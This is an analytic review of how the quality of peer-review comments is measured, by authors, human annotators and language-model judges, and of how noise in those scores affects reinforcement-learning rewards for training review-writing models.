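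Accurate comments were also more likely to get a high score for specificity. D'Arcy and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more precise when it was more confident, or that readers perceive a true comment as more specific. Their example is a complaint that the paper has only one baseline, which seems to show an understanding of the paper if it is true but looks like boilerplate if the paper has several. RevUtil's annotators had little opportunity to make this mistake because they did not see the papers. Authors almost always know whether a comment is true, so their specificity scores may partly measure correctness.

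Later surveys reached more authors but asked about the feedback as a whole. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports answers from authors at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and STOC, a conference on the theory of computing. Over 90% called the tool's feedback very or mostly helpful, while "over half" found it mostly or entirely factual. Some authors apparently found the feedback helpful despite a fair number of errors, so overall helpfulness is a poor guide to individual comments. Among the ICML respondents, 31% said the feedback had led them to run entirely new experiments, which is closer to a measure of actionability.

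*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports how authors and programme committee members at AAAI-26, another large AI conference, rated AI and human reviews on nine criteria. The AI reviews did better on six. Authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their own papers were accepted or rejected, so they probably weren't reacting to the decision. If the AI reviews were longer, their length might explain the preference, because thoroughness resembles coverage, the score that padding raised most at NeurIPS.

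No study appears to have had a paper's authors and outside experts score the same review comments on the same scale. In the closest study, by Goldberg and colleagues, authors and outsiders answered the same questions about the same reviews, but they rated whole reviews rather than single comments. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists rated single criticisms, but the papers' authors did not. We therefore don't know how well scores like RevUtil's predict how authors would rate the comments.

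### The ICLR 2025 trial of feedback to reviewers

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested a system that suggests improvements to reviewers before the authors see their comments. It uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to look for vague comments, questions that the paper already answers and unprofessional remarks. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive feedback. Reviewers who received it revised 26.6% of their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group.

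Two AI researchers, who were not the reviewed papers' authors and did not know which version was which, preferred the revised review to the original 89% of the time. This is the most direct evidence that the comments improved. The judges compared 100 pairs, all from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The 89% therefore applies to reviewers who took most of the advice, but only 23.6% of those who received feedback adopted any of it. Reviewers who made revisions also added 80 words on average, and the judges could see the difference in length.

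One reviewer complained that a paper paid little attention to visual tasks other than classification. After receiving feedback, the reviewer kept the sentence and added the system's two sample questions word for word, asking how the authors might adapt their approach to other tasks and what "unique challenges" would arise. An annotator would probably give the revised comment a higher actionability score, but only the authors could say whether the questions helped them.

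In the trial, authors' rebuttals, their written replies to reviews, averaged 855 words in the feedback group and 807 in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that clearer and more actionable reviews allowed authors to respond in more detail. But rebuttals to reviews that stayed the same after feedback averaged 840 words, also more than in the control group. Reviewers left about three quarters of the reviews that received feedback unchanged, so rebuttals to these account for about half of the 48-word difference, even though the comments in them hadn't improved. Authors may have written more because other reviews of the same paper had improved, or because reviewers who received feedback took a more active part in the discussion. Longer rebuttals are also ambiguous, since authors need space both to describe a change and to argue against one.

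*Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, a post on the conference blog, describes plans for a voluntary survey of authors, reviewers and area chairs after the decisions. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the paper by Thakkar and colleagues, reports no author ratings. Its claim that specificity and actionability improved is based on the two judges and on changes in the text.

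### Rebuttals and revisions as evidence

Researchers can also infer actionability from how authors respond to comments. Wu and colleagues sort authors' replies to individual comments into five categories, ranked from most to least actionable: a concrete revision, a specific plan, a vague commitment to revise, a defence without change, and a deflection. Such replies are plentiful, and they reflect effort, since running an experiment takes more work than ticking a box marked "helpful". Annotators can also classify the replies consistently, with a kappa of 0.79, though this measures agreement on what the authors wrote rather than on whether the comment was clear.

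A vague comment can still lead to a thorough revision. One ICLR 2025 reviewer wanted more detail on "the experimental setup and tool flow". Thakkar and colleagues' system prompted the reviewer to specify whether this meant the hardware, the software versions, the training settings or something else. If diligent authors add all of these, their reply falls into the top category, although the comment would score about 3 on RevUtil's scale, which means the action is explicit but vague. *ActReview* describes the same pattern, in which reviewers often identify a problem without suggesting a fix and the rebuttal frequently supplies one.

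The opposite error occurs when authors rightly reject a precise comment. Suppose another reviewer asks the authors to report their method's accuracy with a particular language model, and Table 3 already reports it. The request is explicit and concrete, so it would score 5 on RevUtil's scale. The authors point to the table and change nothing, which puts their reply in the fourth category. Wu and colleagues pair comments on the same paper and topic and prefer the one with the higher-ranked reply, which here would be the vague comment. In about 75% of their 21,822 pairs, the lower-ranked reply is a defence without change, but it is unclear how often those authors were right.

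Ranking a mistaken request low makes sense if the goal is to find comments that improve papers. But whether authors revise also depends on how important the comment seemed, how much work it required and how much they wanted to please the reviewer. Promising a revision takes little effort, and authors have a reason to do it because the reviewers they are answering can still change their scores. About 31% of reviewers at ICLR 2025 changed their scores during the rebuttal period.

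Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rebuttals are noisy but expect a large dataset to provide enough signal. It will if the errors are random. Suppose authors revise their paper after 70% of concrete comments and 50% of vague ones. When only one comment in a concrete-vague pair leads to a revision, it will be the concrete one 70% of the time, and a model can learn the right preference from enough pairs. But if vague comments mostly ask for easy changes and authors act on 80% of them, the concrete comment is the one that leads to a revision in only 37% of such pairs, and more data will strengthen the wrong preference. Comparing comments on the same paper removes differences in diligence between authors, and comparing them on the same topic removes some differences in how much work the changes take, but neither removes the authors' preference for easy changes within a topic.

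The way researchers select comments can also exclude unsuccessful ones. Wu and colleagues discard comments for which they find no matching reply, although a missing reply may mean that the comment gave the authors nothing they could act on. For its benchmark, *ActReview* keeps only comments whose replies contain a concrete action. Where the reviewer had responded, its annotators also checked that the later discussion still supported that action. This helps to identify sound revisions, but a dataset without unsuccessful comments can't show which comments fail to prompt a revision.

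Outsiders may also misjudge whether authors dealt with a comment. Bucur and colleagues compared labels for eleven comments. The original reviewers' answers to this question differed from the researchers' by 0.38 and from the peers' by 0.34, on a measure where random answers would score 0.67. Both gaps were larger than those for whether the comment required action.

Bucur and colleagues' scheme would at least distinguish the two problem cases. Authors mark whether they agree with a comment, and the reviewer or an editor separately marks whether the authors addressed it. The authors who expanded their experimental setup would agree with the comment, and those who pointed to Table 3 would disagree. Researchers would still have to ask both sets of authors how clear the request was.

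## Language models as annotators

A language model can score every comment at a large conference, which would be far too much work for recruited experts or authors. Its scores can still be unreliable in several ways, which different kinds of agreement reveal. Having a model score the same comments twice shows how much random error one run contains, and comparing it with other models shows how much the scores depend on the choice of model. Neither comparison shows whether the scores match those people would give, since even a model that gave every comment a 3 would be perfectly consistent between runs.

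Repeated runs are informative only if the model's settings allow its answers to vary. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable word. At temperature zero it almost always picks the most probable one, so a model that assigns slightly more probability to a 3 than to a 5 will answer 3 every time, and repeated runs won't show how close the two probabilities were. Sadallah and colleagues ran their model evaluations at temperature zero.

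### Agreement with itself and with other models

*ReviewMap* has the most detailed figures on both kinds of agreement. Three openly available models (Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3-Super) each labelled 17,654 comments three times, at temperature 0.6. The comments were on 500 ICLR 2026 papers. The models' input included each paper's title, abstract, keywords and reviewer scores, but not its full text.

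The models first labelled the kind of evaluation a comment makes. An "assessment" is about whether the paper's claims hold up or its methods meet the field's standards, while a "calibration" is about how much the contribution matters. For each assessment, the models then labelled whether it tests a specific claim and whether it applies a general standard. For each calibration, they labelled whether the reviewer gives traceable evidence for the judgement. *ReviewMap* calls this last label "grounded", but it is closer to RevUtil's verifiability. None of the labels is specificity or actionability, so the results only show how consistently models annotate reviews in general.

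| Label | Qwen with itself | Gemma with itself | Nemotron with itself | Average between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of evaluation | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Tests a specific claim | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Applies a general standard | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Gives evidence for a value judgement | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

The models agree well with themselves and each other on the kind of evaluation. On evidence, Gemma agrees almost perfectly with itself, but its kappa is only 0.29 with Qwen and 0.48 with Nemotron. The pattern holds when *ReviewMap* restricts both comparisons to the same comments, so differences in the comments don't explain it.

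Most of the disagreement with Qwen comes from differences in how often each model answers yes. The published agreement rates and kappas imply that Qwen gave one of the two answers to about 88% of the value judgements, while Gemma gave that answer to about 61% and Nemotron to about 52%. The figures don't show whether that answer was yes or no. Given these rates, Qwen and Nemotron had to disagree on at least 36% of comments, and they disagreed on 38.5%. Qwen and Gemma had to disagree on at least 27% and disagreed on 29.5%. These estimates combine slightly different sets of comments, but they fit the suggestion in *ReviewMap* that each model has its own threshold. Nemotron and Gemma had to disagree on only 9% of comments but disagreed on 26%, so they often differed about which judgements have evidence behind them.

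A majority vote over several runs of one model can't correct the model's threshold, because every run uses the same one. The prompt may have contributed to the problem by defining evidence in two ways. Under its guideline, any traceable evidence counts, including a comparison with other work, but under its final instructions the comment must refer to "a specific assessment". Some models may have relied more on one definition than others did, though no one has tested this. No people labelled the comments for evidence, so it is also unknown which model's threshold is closest to a human reader's.

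People labelled the kind of evaluation for 470 other comments. The three open models' combined label had a kappa of 0.63 with the most common label from five human annotators. A second panel of stronger commercial models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) reached 0.69. The two panels agreed much better with each other, at 0.84, but both labelled more comments as calibrations than the human majority did (75 each, compared with 51). Among 189 comments from the "Weaknesses" sections of reviews, people found one calibration and the open panel found 14. High agreement between models can therefore come from shared errors.

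Disagreement between models is still a useful warning that the panel's label may differ from the human majority's. The open panel matched the human majority on 95.8% of the comments on which all three models agreed, but on only 56.5% of the others. These rates and the overall rate of 90% imply that the models split on about 69 of the 470 comments, and that these comments account for about 30 of the panel's 47 mismatches. All three models agreed on the other 17 or so, so checking for disagreement would not have flagged them.

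### Agreement with people on RevUtil's labels

Sadallah and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then a leading model, and a range of smaller ones on the 1,430 comments that people had scored. In the zero-shot test, the models received the scales but no scored examples and had to give all four scores at once.

The researchers also trained small models. They first had GPT-4o score 10,000 new comments under better conditions, with a separate request for each label and 25 scored examples in the prompt, each with a written explanation. They trained on 9,000 of these comments and tested on the other 1,000. The best model overall was Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

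| Annotator compared with each person | Actionability | Grounding and specificity | Verifiability | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.614 | 0.435 | 0.495 | 0.511 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.397 | 0.517 | 0.150 | 0.396 |
| Prometheus-2 (7 billion parameters), zero-shot | 0.075 | 0.115 | 0.174 | 0.199 |
| Llama (8 billion), zero-shot | 0.311 | 0.271 | 0.177 | 0.247 |
| Llama (8 billion), trained | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.350 | 0.474 |
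| Llama (3 billion), trained | 0.464 | 0.479 | 0.356 | 0.453 |

The values are quadratic-weighted kappas, averaged over the three human annotators. Prometheus-2 was built to score text against a rubric, but it does worse on these labels than an ordinary Llama model of similar size. Training a model as a general judge is therefore poor evidence that it can apply these scales.

In the table, the trained Llama scores far higher than GPT-4o on actionability, but GPT-4o was given no examples. Sadallah and colleagues also compare the Llama with GPT-4o under the better conditions, using only comments on which at least two people had agreed. The gap is then very small for actionability (0.550 against 0.544) and modest for grounding and specificity (0.563 against 0.517). The training mostly reproduced GPT-4o's scoring in a model that a university can run itself.

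The Llama agreed more with GPT-4o than with people. On the 1,000 test comments, its kappa with GPT-4o's scores was 0.709 for actionability and 0.692 for grounding and specificity, compared with 0.510 and 0.526 with the human annotators. Part of the difference is due to random variation in single human scores, which no model could predict. Some of the rest may come from the Llama learning GPT-4o's mistakes. Performance levelled off after about 5,000 training comments, so more labels from GPT-4o would probably have added little.

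### How a model can agree with people better than they agree with each other

On grounding and specificity, the trained Llama's average kappa with a human annotator is 0.526, compared with 0.435 between two humans. The advantage holds for each of the three annotators. The model's kappas with them are 0.454, 0.499 and 0.625, while each person's average with the other two is between 0.42 and 0.45.

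This can happen because a comparison between two people includes both people's errors. Suppose each person's score is the comment's own level plus a random error. A scorer that always returned the comment's level would differ from each person by only one error, so its average squared difference would be half as large. If two people have a kappa of r, this ideal scorer would have a kappa with each of them of

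2r / (1 + r)

For grounding and specificity, the correlation between annotators is 0.435, and the ideal scorer would reach about 0.61. The Llama model's 0.526 falls between the two. For actionability, the annotators' correlation is 0.614 and the ideal scorer would reach about 0.76, so the model's 0.510 is much further below the ideal. The model is a better substitute for these annotators on grounding than on actionability, mainly because the annotators agree less with each other on grounding.

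A model can also raise its kappa by giving middle scores to comments it can't place at either end of the scale. Suppose people give half the comments a 1 and half a 5, and a model can identify the right score for only half of them. If it guesses 1 or 5 at random for the rest, it matches the human score 75% of the time and has a kappa of 0.5. If it gives the rest a 3, it matches only 50% of the time, but its kappa rises to 0.67, because errors are squared and a four-point error therefore counts four times as much as a two-point one.

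Neither explanation requires the model to be right about grounding. In the calculation, a comment's "level" is whatever the three annotators have in common, including any shared misreading. They scored the comments without the papers, and two of them had been selected because they read the scales as the designers do. A model could come close to their consensus by detecting that a comment mentions a table or figure, with no information about whether the authors could find the problem there.

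The individual kappas are another reason for caution. On grounding and specificity, the trained Llama's average kappa is only 0.009 higher than zero-shot GPT-4o's 0.517. The Llama agrees better than GPT-4o with one annotator (0.625 against 0.540), worse with another (0.454 against 0.514), and about equally well with the third. The study's team wrote the scored examples behind the training labels, and the main author was also one of the annotators. If the main author is the annotator with the 0.625 kappa, the Llama may have learned the designers' reading of the scale better than anyone else's.

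### GPT-4o's systematic errors

Averages over 1,430 comments can hide errors that recur on one kind of comment. To find them, Sadallah and colleagues examined 40 comments, ten for each label, on which GPT-4o's score was more than two points from the human majority. GPT-4o scored nine of the ten actionability comments too low, often treating questions as vague. On grounding and specificity, it often marked down remarks about the whole paper, such as complaints about writing or formatting. On verifiability, it missed claims or found them in neutral statements. It also scored most of the helpfulness comments too low.

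The 90% figure for actionability is less striking than it looks, because it comes from only ten comments and the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The way the researchers chose the comments also favours underestimates. When people scored a comment 5, a model can only err by scoring it too low, and human majority scores average about 4 out of 5, so even a model that scored at random would make most of its large errors by scoring too low.

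Results for all 1,430 comments are better evidence that GPT-4o was too strict about actionability. Its average Spearman correlation with the annotators, which strictness does not affect, was 0.483, well above its zero-shot kappa of 0.397. Between two people, the correlation was slightly below the kappa. For grounding and specificity, GPT-4o's correlation (0.504) and kappa (0.517) were about equal, so there is no sign that it was generally too strict on that label. The trained Llama had a smaller gap on actionability, with a correlation of 0.556 and a kappa of 0.510. This gap may help explain why Kuznetsov and colleagues, who used a small model trained on the same labels, found an average actionability of only about 2.5 in conference reviews.

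One published example shows how GPT-4o misjudged questions. A reviewer notes that "fig 8" shows images at focusing distances of 1 and 5 metres, both in the training data, then asks about other distances and whether the method generalises well. People gave the comment a 5 for actionability, while GPT-4o gave it a 2.

Under RevUtil's rules, a question is explicit if it implies a direct action. This one implies that the authors should test the method at distances missing from the training data and report the results. They would know how to do that, so the action is explicit and concrete, and the comment scores 5. An annotator who considered the request only implied would give it a 4, and one who wanted the reviewer to name the new distances might give it a 3. An annotator would need both objections to give it a 2, and that score is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' own example of a 5, a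 question about what would happen with a different evaluation metric.

GPT-4o's explanation was that the comment identifies an area for improvement but gives no "specific guidance on how to address this issue". This standard is stricter than RevUtil's, which requires only that the authors would know what to do. It is closer to the scale of Wu and colleagues, who reserve the top score for comments that contain a short plan.

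GPT-4o didn't apply the stricter standard consistently. It gave a 5 to the request for details on solving an optimisation problem, but a 3 to the equally open-ended request about the Arabic dataset. The first reviewer writes that the authors "should add some details", and this direct instruction may have made the request seem more concrete than it was.

When scoring grounding, GPT-4o sometimes seemed to require that a comment name a section, table or figure. One reviewer objected that a comparison was unfair because the method and its competitors used different training settings, and suggested reproducing the competitors' results with the same settings. People gave the comment a 5, for fully grounded, while GPT-4o gave it a 3, for weakly grounded but specific. Under RevUtil's guidelines, a reference counts if authors can work it out from the content, so the human score fits them better.

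The explanations do little to guard against such errors. A human checker rated 25 of GPT-4o's explanations for each label on whether they followed the guidelines and justified the score. The average ratings were 4.16 out of 5 for actionability, 4.32 for grounding and specificity, and 3.64 for verifiability. But an explanation can be persuasive even when most people would give a different score. Asking zero-shot GPT-4o to write an explanation before each score lowered its kappa from 0.397 to 0.279 for actionability and from 0.517 to 0.464 for grounding and specificity.

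### Scores in the middle of the scale

GPT-4o's most common score on the 10,000 training comments was 3. Its next most common score was 5 for actionability and for grounding and specificity. The human scores are concentrated at 5 and 1. Sadallah and colleagues acknowledge that this shows some divergence from human judgement.

Some of the gap is an artefact. The human distribution omits comments without a majority score, which exaggerates the share of common scores, and the two sets contain different mixes of conferences. The researchers could remove both problems by comparing GPT-4o's scores on the 1,430 human-scored comments with all the individual human scores, including those for comments without a majority.

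If the difference is real, how much it matters depends on how people use the scores. GPT-4o might put comments in the right order while compressing the scale, in which case a researcher who wanted to pick the better of two comments could still mostly rely on its scores. But a tool that flags every comment below 4 would flag too many. A model that gives most comments a 3 also produces many ties, which hide differences people would see.

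### Giving the model the full paper

Human annotators scored RevUtil's comments without the papers, and so did GPT-4o in the main tests. To check the effect of leaving out the papers, Sadallah and colleagues took 100 comments with a human majority score and had GPT-4o score each one twice, once with the comment alone and once with the comment and the paper's full text, excluding references. They measured agreement with the human scores in three ways.

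| Label | Change in agreement when GPT-4o had the paper | Scores that stayed the same or moved one point |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | Fell by 0.05 to 0.11 | 82% |
| Grounding and specificity | Fell by 0.03 to 0.05 | 93% |
| Verifiability | Rose by 0.03 to 0.07 | 89% |
| Helpfulness | Fell by 0.05 to 0.12 | 93% |

Sadallah and colleagues suggest that the long text distracted GPT-4o, a known weakness of language models. They also conclude that GPT-4o rarely used the paper to reach a very different score. This is fair for three of the labels, but 18% of the actionability scores changed by two points or more. With 100 comments, the smaller changes could be noise, especially those for grounding and specificity.

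Agreement may also be lower because the paper improved some of GPT-4o's scores. For example, the paper's account of its data collection may show that an apparently clear request is impractical. People scored the comments without the paper, so a justified change in GPT-4o's score counts as an error. Agreement on verifiability may have improved because the paper helps a reader see whether a comment makes a claim that needs support, but people scored that label without the paper too. To find out whether the paper distracted GPT-4o or improved its judgement, researchers could ask authors, or experts who have read the paper, to rate the comments whose scores changed most.

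### Newer judge models

Researchers now use newer models in place of GPT-4o, but mostly to compare reviewing systems rather than to measure agreement on single comments. *CoCoReviewBench* used GPT-5-Mini at temperature zero to score human and AI comments on ICLR and NeurIPS papers. Two of its scales, grounding and verifiability, closely follow RevUtil's definitions, but actionability was not one of its scales.

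GPT-5-Mini gave human comments an average of 3.75 for grounding and 2.38 for verifiability. It gave GPT-5.2's comments 4.67 and 3.16, Gemini 3 Pro's 4.44 and 2.72, and its own 4.52 and 2.91. It scored GPT-5.2's comments above its own, so it did not simply favor its own writing, but both models come from OpenAI and may rate how well a comment is supported in similar ways. *CoCoReviewBench* describes human checks of how comments were sorted into topics, how similar comments were grouped and how mistaken ones were detected, but not of GPT-5-Mini's scores for grounding or verifiability.

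The judge's verifiability scores look low next to RevUtil's, where human annotators' average scores for comments from the same two conferences ranged from 3.33 to 4.54, depending on the year. The comparison is rough, because RevUtil's averages leave out comments without a majority score and *CoCoReviewBench* scores comments by topic. But a gap of almost a full point or more suggests that GPT-5-Mini requires more support for a claim than people do. If it gives little credit for appeals to common knowledge, human reviewers who write briefly for other specialists would score lower than AI systems that spell out every reason. Some of the AI systems' lead over human reviewers could then come from how the judge scores verifiability.

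Fang and colleagues tried to reduce this kind of bias by averaging the scores of three judges: GPT-5.4 nano, DeepSeek-V4 flash and the small model from the RevUtil study. Their own system, ProReviewer, had the highest average both before and after they put each judge's scores on a common scale to keep a judge with a wider spread from dominating. The RevUtil model's training labels came from GPT-4o, although Fang and colleagues describe the model as trained on human annotations. All three judges' scores therefore derive from language models, which makes the panel less varied than it seems.

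The human evaluation partly tests the panel, and the evaluators' preferences broadly matched the judges' scores, though the match was weaker for close competitors. On grounding, the judges put ProReviewer slightly behind TreeReview, a system that investigates a paper through a branching set of questions (0.64 against 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1), but people preferred ProReviewer. On verifiability, the judges gave TreeReview a clear lead of 0.51 to 0.40, but people were almost evenly split, preferring TreeReview in 49.2% of comparisons and ProReviewer in 46.5%.

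Reliable comparisons between systems are easier to achieve than reliable scores for single comments. Averaging over 1,000 papers removes most random error, so a judge with a low kappa can still put very different systems in the right order. Averaging does not remove errors that favour one system's style. According to *ReviewMap*, Amirshahi and colleagues (2026) found that automatic review metrics based on language models react to rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged. Running a judge repeatedly on the same text would not reveal this sensitivity to wording.

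### The alternative annotator test

There is no agreed kappa threshold for replacing a human annotator with a model, so a high kappa alone isn't enough to decide. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical procedure for making this decision in *The alternative annotator test for LLM-as-a-judge*. It requires at least three people who have labelled the same items, and it tests whether the model represents the group as well as one of its members does.

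The researcher leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person's ratings and the model's with those of the remaining annotators. For example, if three people rate a comment 5, 4 and 2 for actionability and the model rates it 4, leaving out the third person means comparing that person's 2 and the model's 4 with the remaining ratings of 5 and 4.

| Person left out | Remaining scores | Person's average squared distance from them | Model's average squared distance from them | Closer |
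|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who gave 5 | 4 and 2 | 5 | 2 | Model |
| The one who gave 4 | 5 and 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Tie |
| The one who gave 2 | 5 and 4 | 6.5 | 0.5 | Model |

The researcher repeats this for every comment, then calculates the share of comments on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. The model beats that annotator if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance that reflects how much cheaper the model is. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

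RevUtil suits the test well, since the same three people scored all 1,430 comments. Sadallah and colleagues cite Calderon and colleagues on how to write prompts but don't report the test. Judging by the published kappas, the trained Llama would probably pass on grounding and specificity, where its average kappa with any two annotators is at least 0.48 and no annotator's average with the other two is above 0.45. On actionability, the Llama's averages are between 0.49 and 0.53 and the annotators' are between 0.58 and 0.65, so it could pass only with the allowance. These averages are not a substitute for the test, which counts wins comment by comment.

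*ReviewMap* makes a similar comparison for the kind of evaluation. The two model panels' kappas with individual people average 0.58, compared with 0.56 between two people. The paper notes that this overlap does not establish statistical equivalence, which would require an equivalence test.

A model that passes represents these annotators as well as one of them does, under the same conditions. The test carries over their errors, and it favors middle scores when people are split, as the example shows. It can also miss a systematic error on a minority of comments. Suppose 15% of the comments are questions, and the model does worse than the annotator on all of them but is at least as close on 70% of the rest. Its overall share is about 60%. If the annotator's share is 75% and the allowance is 20 points, the model needs only 55%, so it would pass with enough comments. Running the test separately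 on questions would reveal the problem.

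## What low agreement implies for a training reward

People and language models often disagree about how actionable, grounded or specific a review comment is. A simple argument suggests that training will go wrong if researchers turn such scores into rewards:

1. Low agreement means that the scores contain a lot of error.
2. A reward built from the scores inherits that error.
3. Training favours comments whose error happens to raise their score.
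4. So training raises the score more than the quality.

The effect of low agreement on a training reward depends on the kind of error in the scores. Random error mostly slows training. Systematic error recurs for the same kind of comment, so a model can learn to write comments that are scored higher than they should be. Low agreement alone doesn't show which kind of error a set of scores contains.

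### How much error low agreement implies

If we treat weighted kappa as reliability, a score's correlation with true quality is the square root of kappa. For a single RevUtil annotator, that correlation is 0.66 for grounding and specificity (kappa 0.435) and 0.78 for actionability (kappa 0.614). "True quality" here means only what the annotators' scores have in common, which may include a shared misreading.

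A low kappa can exaggerate the annotators' error, though, because kappa falls when ungrounded comments are scarce, even if the annotators are as accurate as before. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) describes a yes/no reward by Youden's index, J, the share of good outputs the reward accepts minus the share of bad outputs it accepts. An annotator who labels 90% of grounded and 90% of ungrounded comments correctly has a J of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, however scarce the ungrounded comments are.

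The scarcity of ungrounded comments still matters for training. If 95% of a model's comments are grounded, about two thirds of all groups of eight contain no ungrounded comment, so any difference in the grounding reward within those groups is error.

Kappa also counts differences in strictness as error, although these cancel out in GRPO if one judge scores the whole group. This matters little for RevUtil, because its annotators disagree mainly for other reasons.

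### What random error costs

Suppose a model writes eight comments whose quality follows a normal distribution, and a researcher keeps the one with the highest score. The table gives the average gain in true quality, in standard deviations. The last column shows how many comments the model would have to write to match the average gain from eight comments under a perfect score.

| Reliability | Gain in quality | Gain in score | Comments needed |
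|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 8 |
| 0.614 (actionability) | 1.12 | 1.82 | 18 |
| 0.435 (grounding and specificity) | 0.94 | 2.16 | 40 |

Random error makes selection less efficient, but the chosen comment is still better than average. Selection raises the score more than the quality, as the argument predicts. At a reliability of 0.435, random error accounts for more than half of the chosen comment's lead over the average score.

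That luck doesn't carry over to the next comment. If a second annotator scored the chosen comment, its lead would shrink to 0.94 on average, because the second annotator's error would be independent of the first's. Reinforcement learning applies the same check, since the model keeps writing new comments and the annotator or judge scores each one afresh. If the errors are random, the average reward can't rise faster than the average quality for long. With yes/no labels, it rises more slowly. Suppose an annotator accepts 90% of good comments and 10% of bad ones. When the share of good comments rises from 50% to 60%, the share rewarded rises only from 50% to 58%.

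Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that a similar picture, choosing among normally distributed outputs with the help of noisy comparisons, fits experiments with language models well. They trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons that a 70-billion-parameter model had labelled in place of people. In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most

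σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. The limit is the same for noisy comparisons as for perfect ones, although noise can keep a model further below it. Once the number of comparisons sets the limit, adding more raises it only slowly. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises it by 14% if p is 1.

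### Comments on the same paper

The calculation for eight comments assumes that they differ as much as the comments in the annotated dataset, which cover many papers and come from many reviewers. In GRPO, one model writes all the comments in a group, and they are all about the same paper, so they probably resemble each other much more.

A score with a true variance of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.4 has a reliability of 0.6. If comments within a group have only a quarter of the true variance, 0.15, and the error stays the same, the reliability within the group is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.4), or 0.27. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight comments from the group then improves quality by 0.37 of its overall standard deviation, compared with 1.10 for eight comments drawn from the whole dataset. Even if the reliability had stayed at 0.6, the gain would have halved to 0.55 because the comments differ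 less in quality. The lower reliability accounts for the rest of the drop.

The one-quarter figure is an assumption. To measure the real value, researchers would need several annotators to score sets of comments that one model wrote about the same paper.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the comments in a group are equally good and their rewards differ only through random error, the advantages are still as large as they would be if the differences were real. The resulting updates point in random directions and tend to cancel out over many papers, but they use up training time.

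### Whether a judge model inherits the error

The reward usually comes from a judge model rather than a single annotator, so the annotators' kappa doesn't measure the reward's reliability. If the judge learns from thousands of scores, random errors, such as those an annotator makes when tired, largely average out because the judge can't predict them from a comment's text, but errors that depend on the text remain.

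The small Llama model that Sadallah and colleagues trained illustrates the difference. Its average published kappa with a single annotator was 0.526 for grounding and specificity and 0.510 for actionability. If we treat these kappas as correlations and divide them by the annotators' own correlations with quality (0.66 and 0.78), we can estimate the model's correlation with the level that the annotators share at about 0.80 for grounding and specificity and 0.65 for actionability. Using the model's rank correlation with the annotators for actionability (0.556) instead of the kappa raises the actionability estimate to about 0.71, which is still lower than the estimate for grounding and specificity.

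Choosing the best of eight with this judge would raise grounding and specificity by about 1.14 standard deviations and actionability by 0.93 (1.01 with the higher figure). Human annotators agree least on grounding and specificity, yet that label would give the better reward, at least at the start of training.

However, the judge's remaining errors are more dangerous than an annotator's because they repeat. At temperature zero, a model gives the same text almost the same score every time. A correlation of 0.80 leaves 36% of the variation in the judge's scores unrelated to what the annotators have in common, and scoring the same text again does not average any of it out. Some of this variation may be too irregular for another model to learn.

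### Experiments with random errors

Most experiments on faulty rewards use mathematics or programming, where a checker can tell whether an answer is right, so researchers can add known errors to the reward and still measure the true result. Before current language models, Jingkang Wang, Yang Liu and Bo Li proposed ways to correct for randomly perturbed rewards in reinforcement learning in 2020.

Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of an incorrect one by J/σ, where J is the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.7. When half the answers are right, the gap is then about 1.41, compared with 2 for an error-free checker. In their theory, wrong answers disappear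 when J is above 0, persist when it is 0, and take over when it is negative. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model that writes Python code showed the same change at 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) used the same error rates in mathematics and, after correcting for the errors, came close to the results of error-free rewards.

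Slower learning can still produce a worse model, because training eventually stops. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that Rad and colleagues' models scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At a J of 0.3, the models scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. The review adds that the loss can be permanent if training penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, as it often does.

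How errors are spread within a group also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. When they reversed all the rewards in a randomly chosen 20% of groups, the average result stayed within one percentage point of training with unaltered rewards, although the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three points. Reversing all the rewards in a group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so at 20% it keeps the correct sign but has 60% of the correct size.

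Errors that affect each output separately lowered the final score more. At an error rate of 10%, the score was 0.863 when Plesner and colleagues reversed all the test results of individual programs and 0.852 when they reversed individual test results, compared with 0.884 for clean rewards. There were only two runs of each. Random errors in scoring review comments would look more like these, since an annotator may misjudge one comment and not the next. The study's most reassuring result is the least relevant to reviewing, because a judge seems unlikely to rank all the comments on a paper in reverse order.

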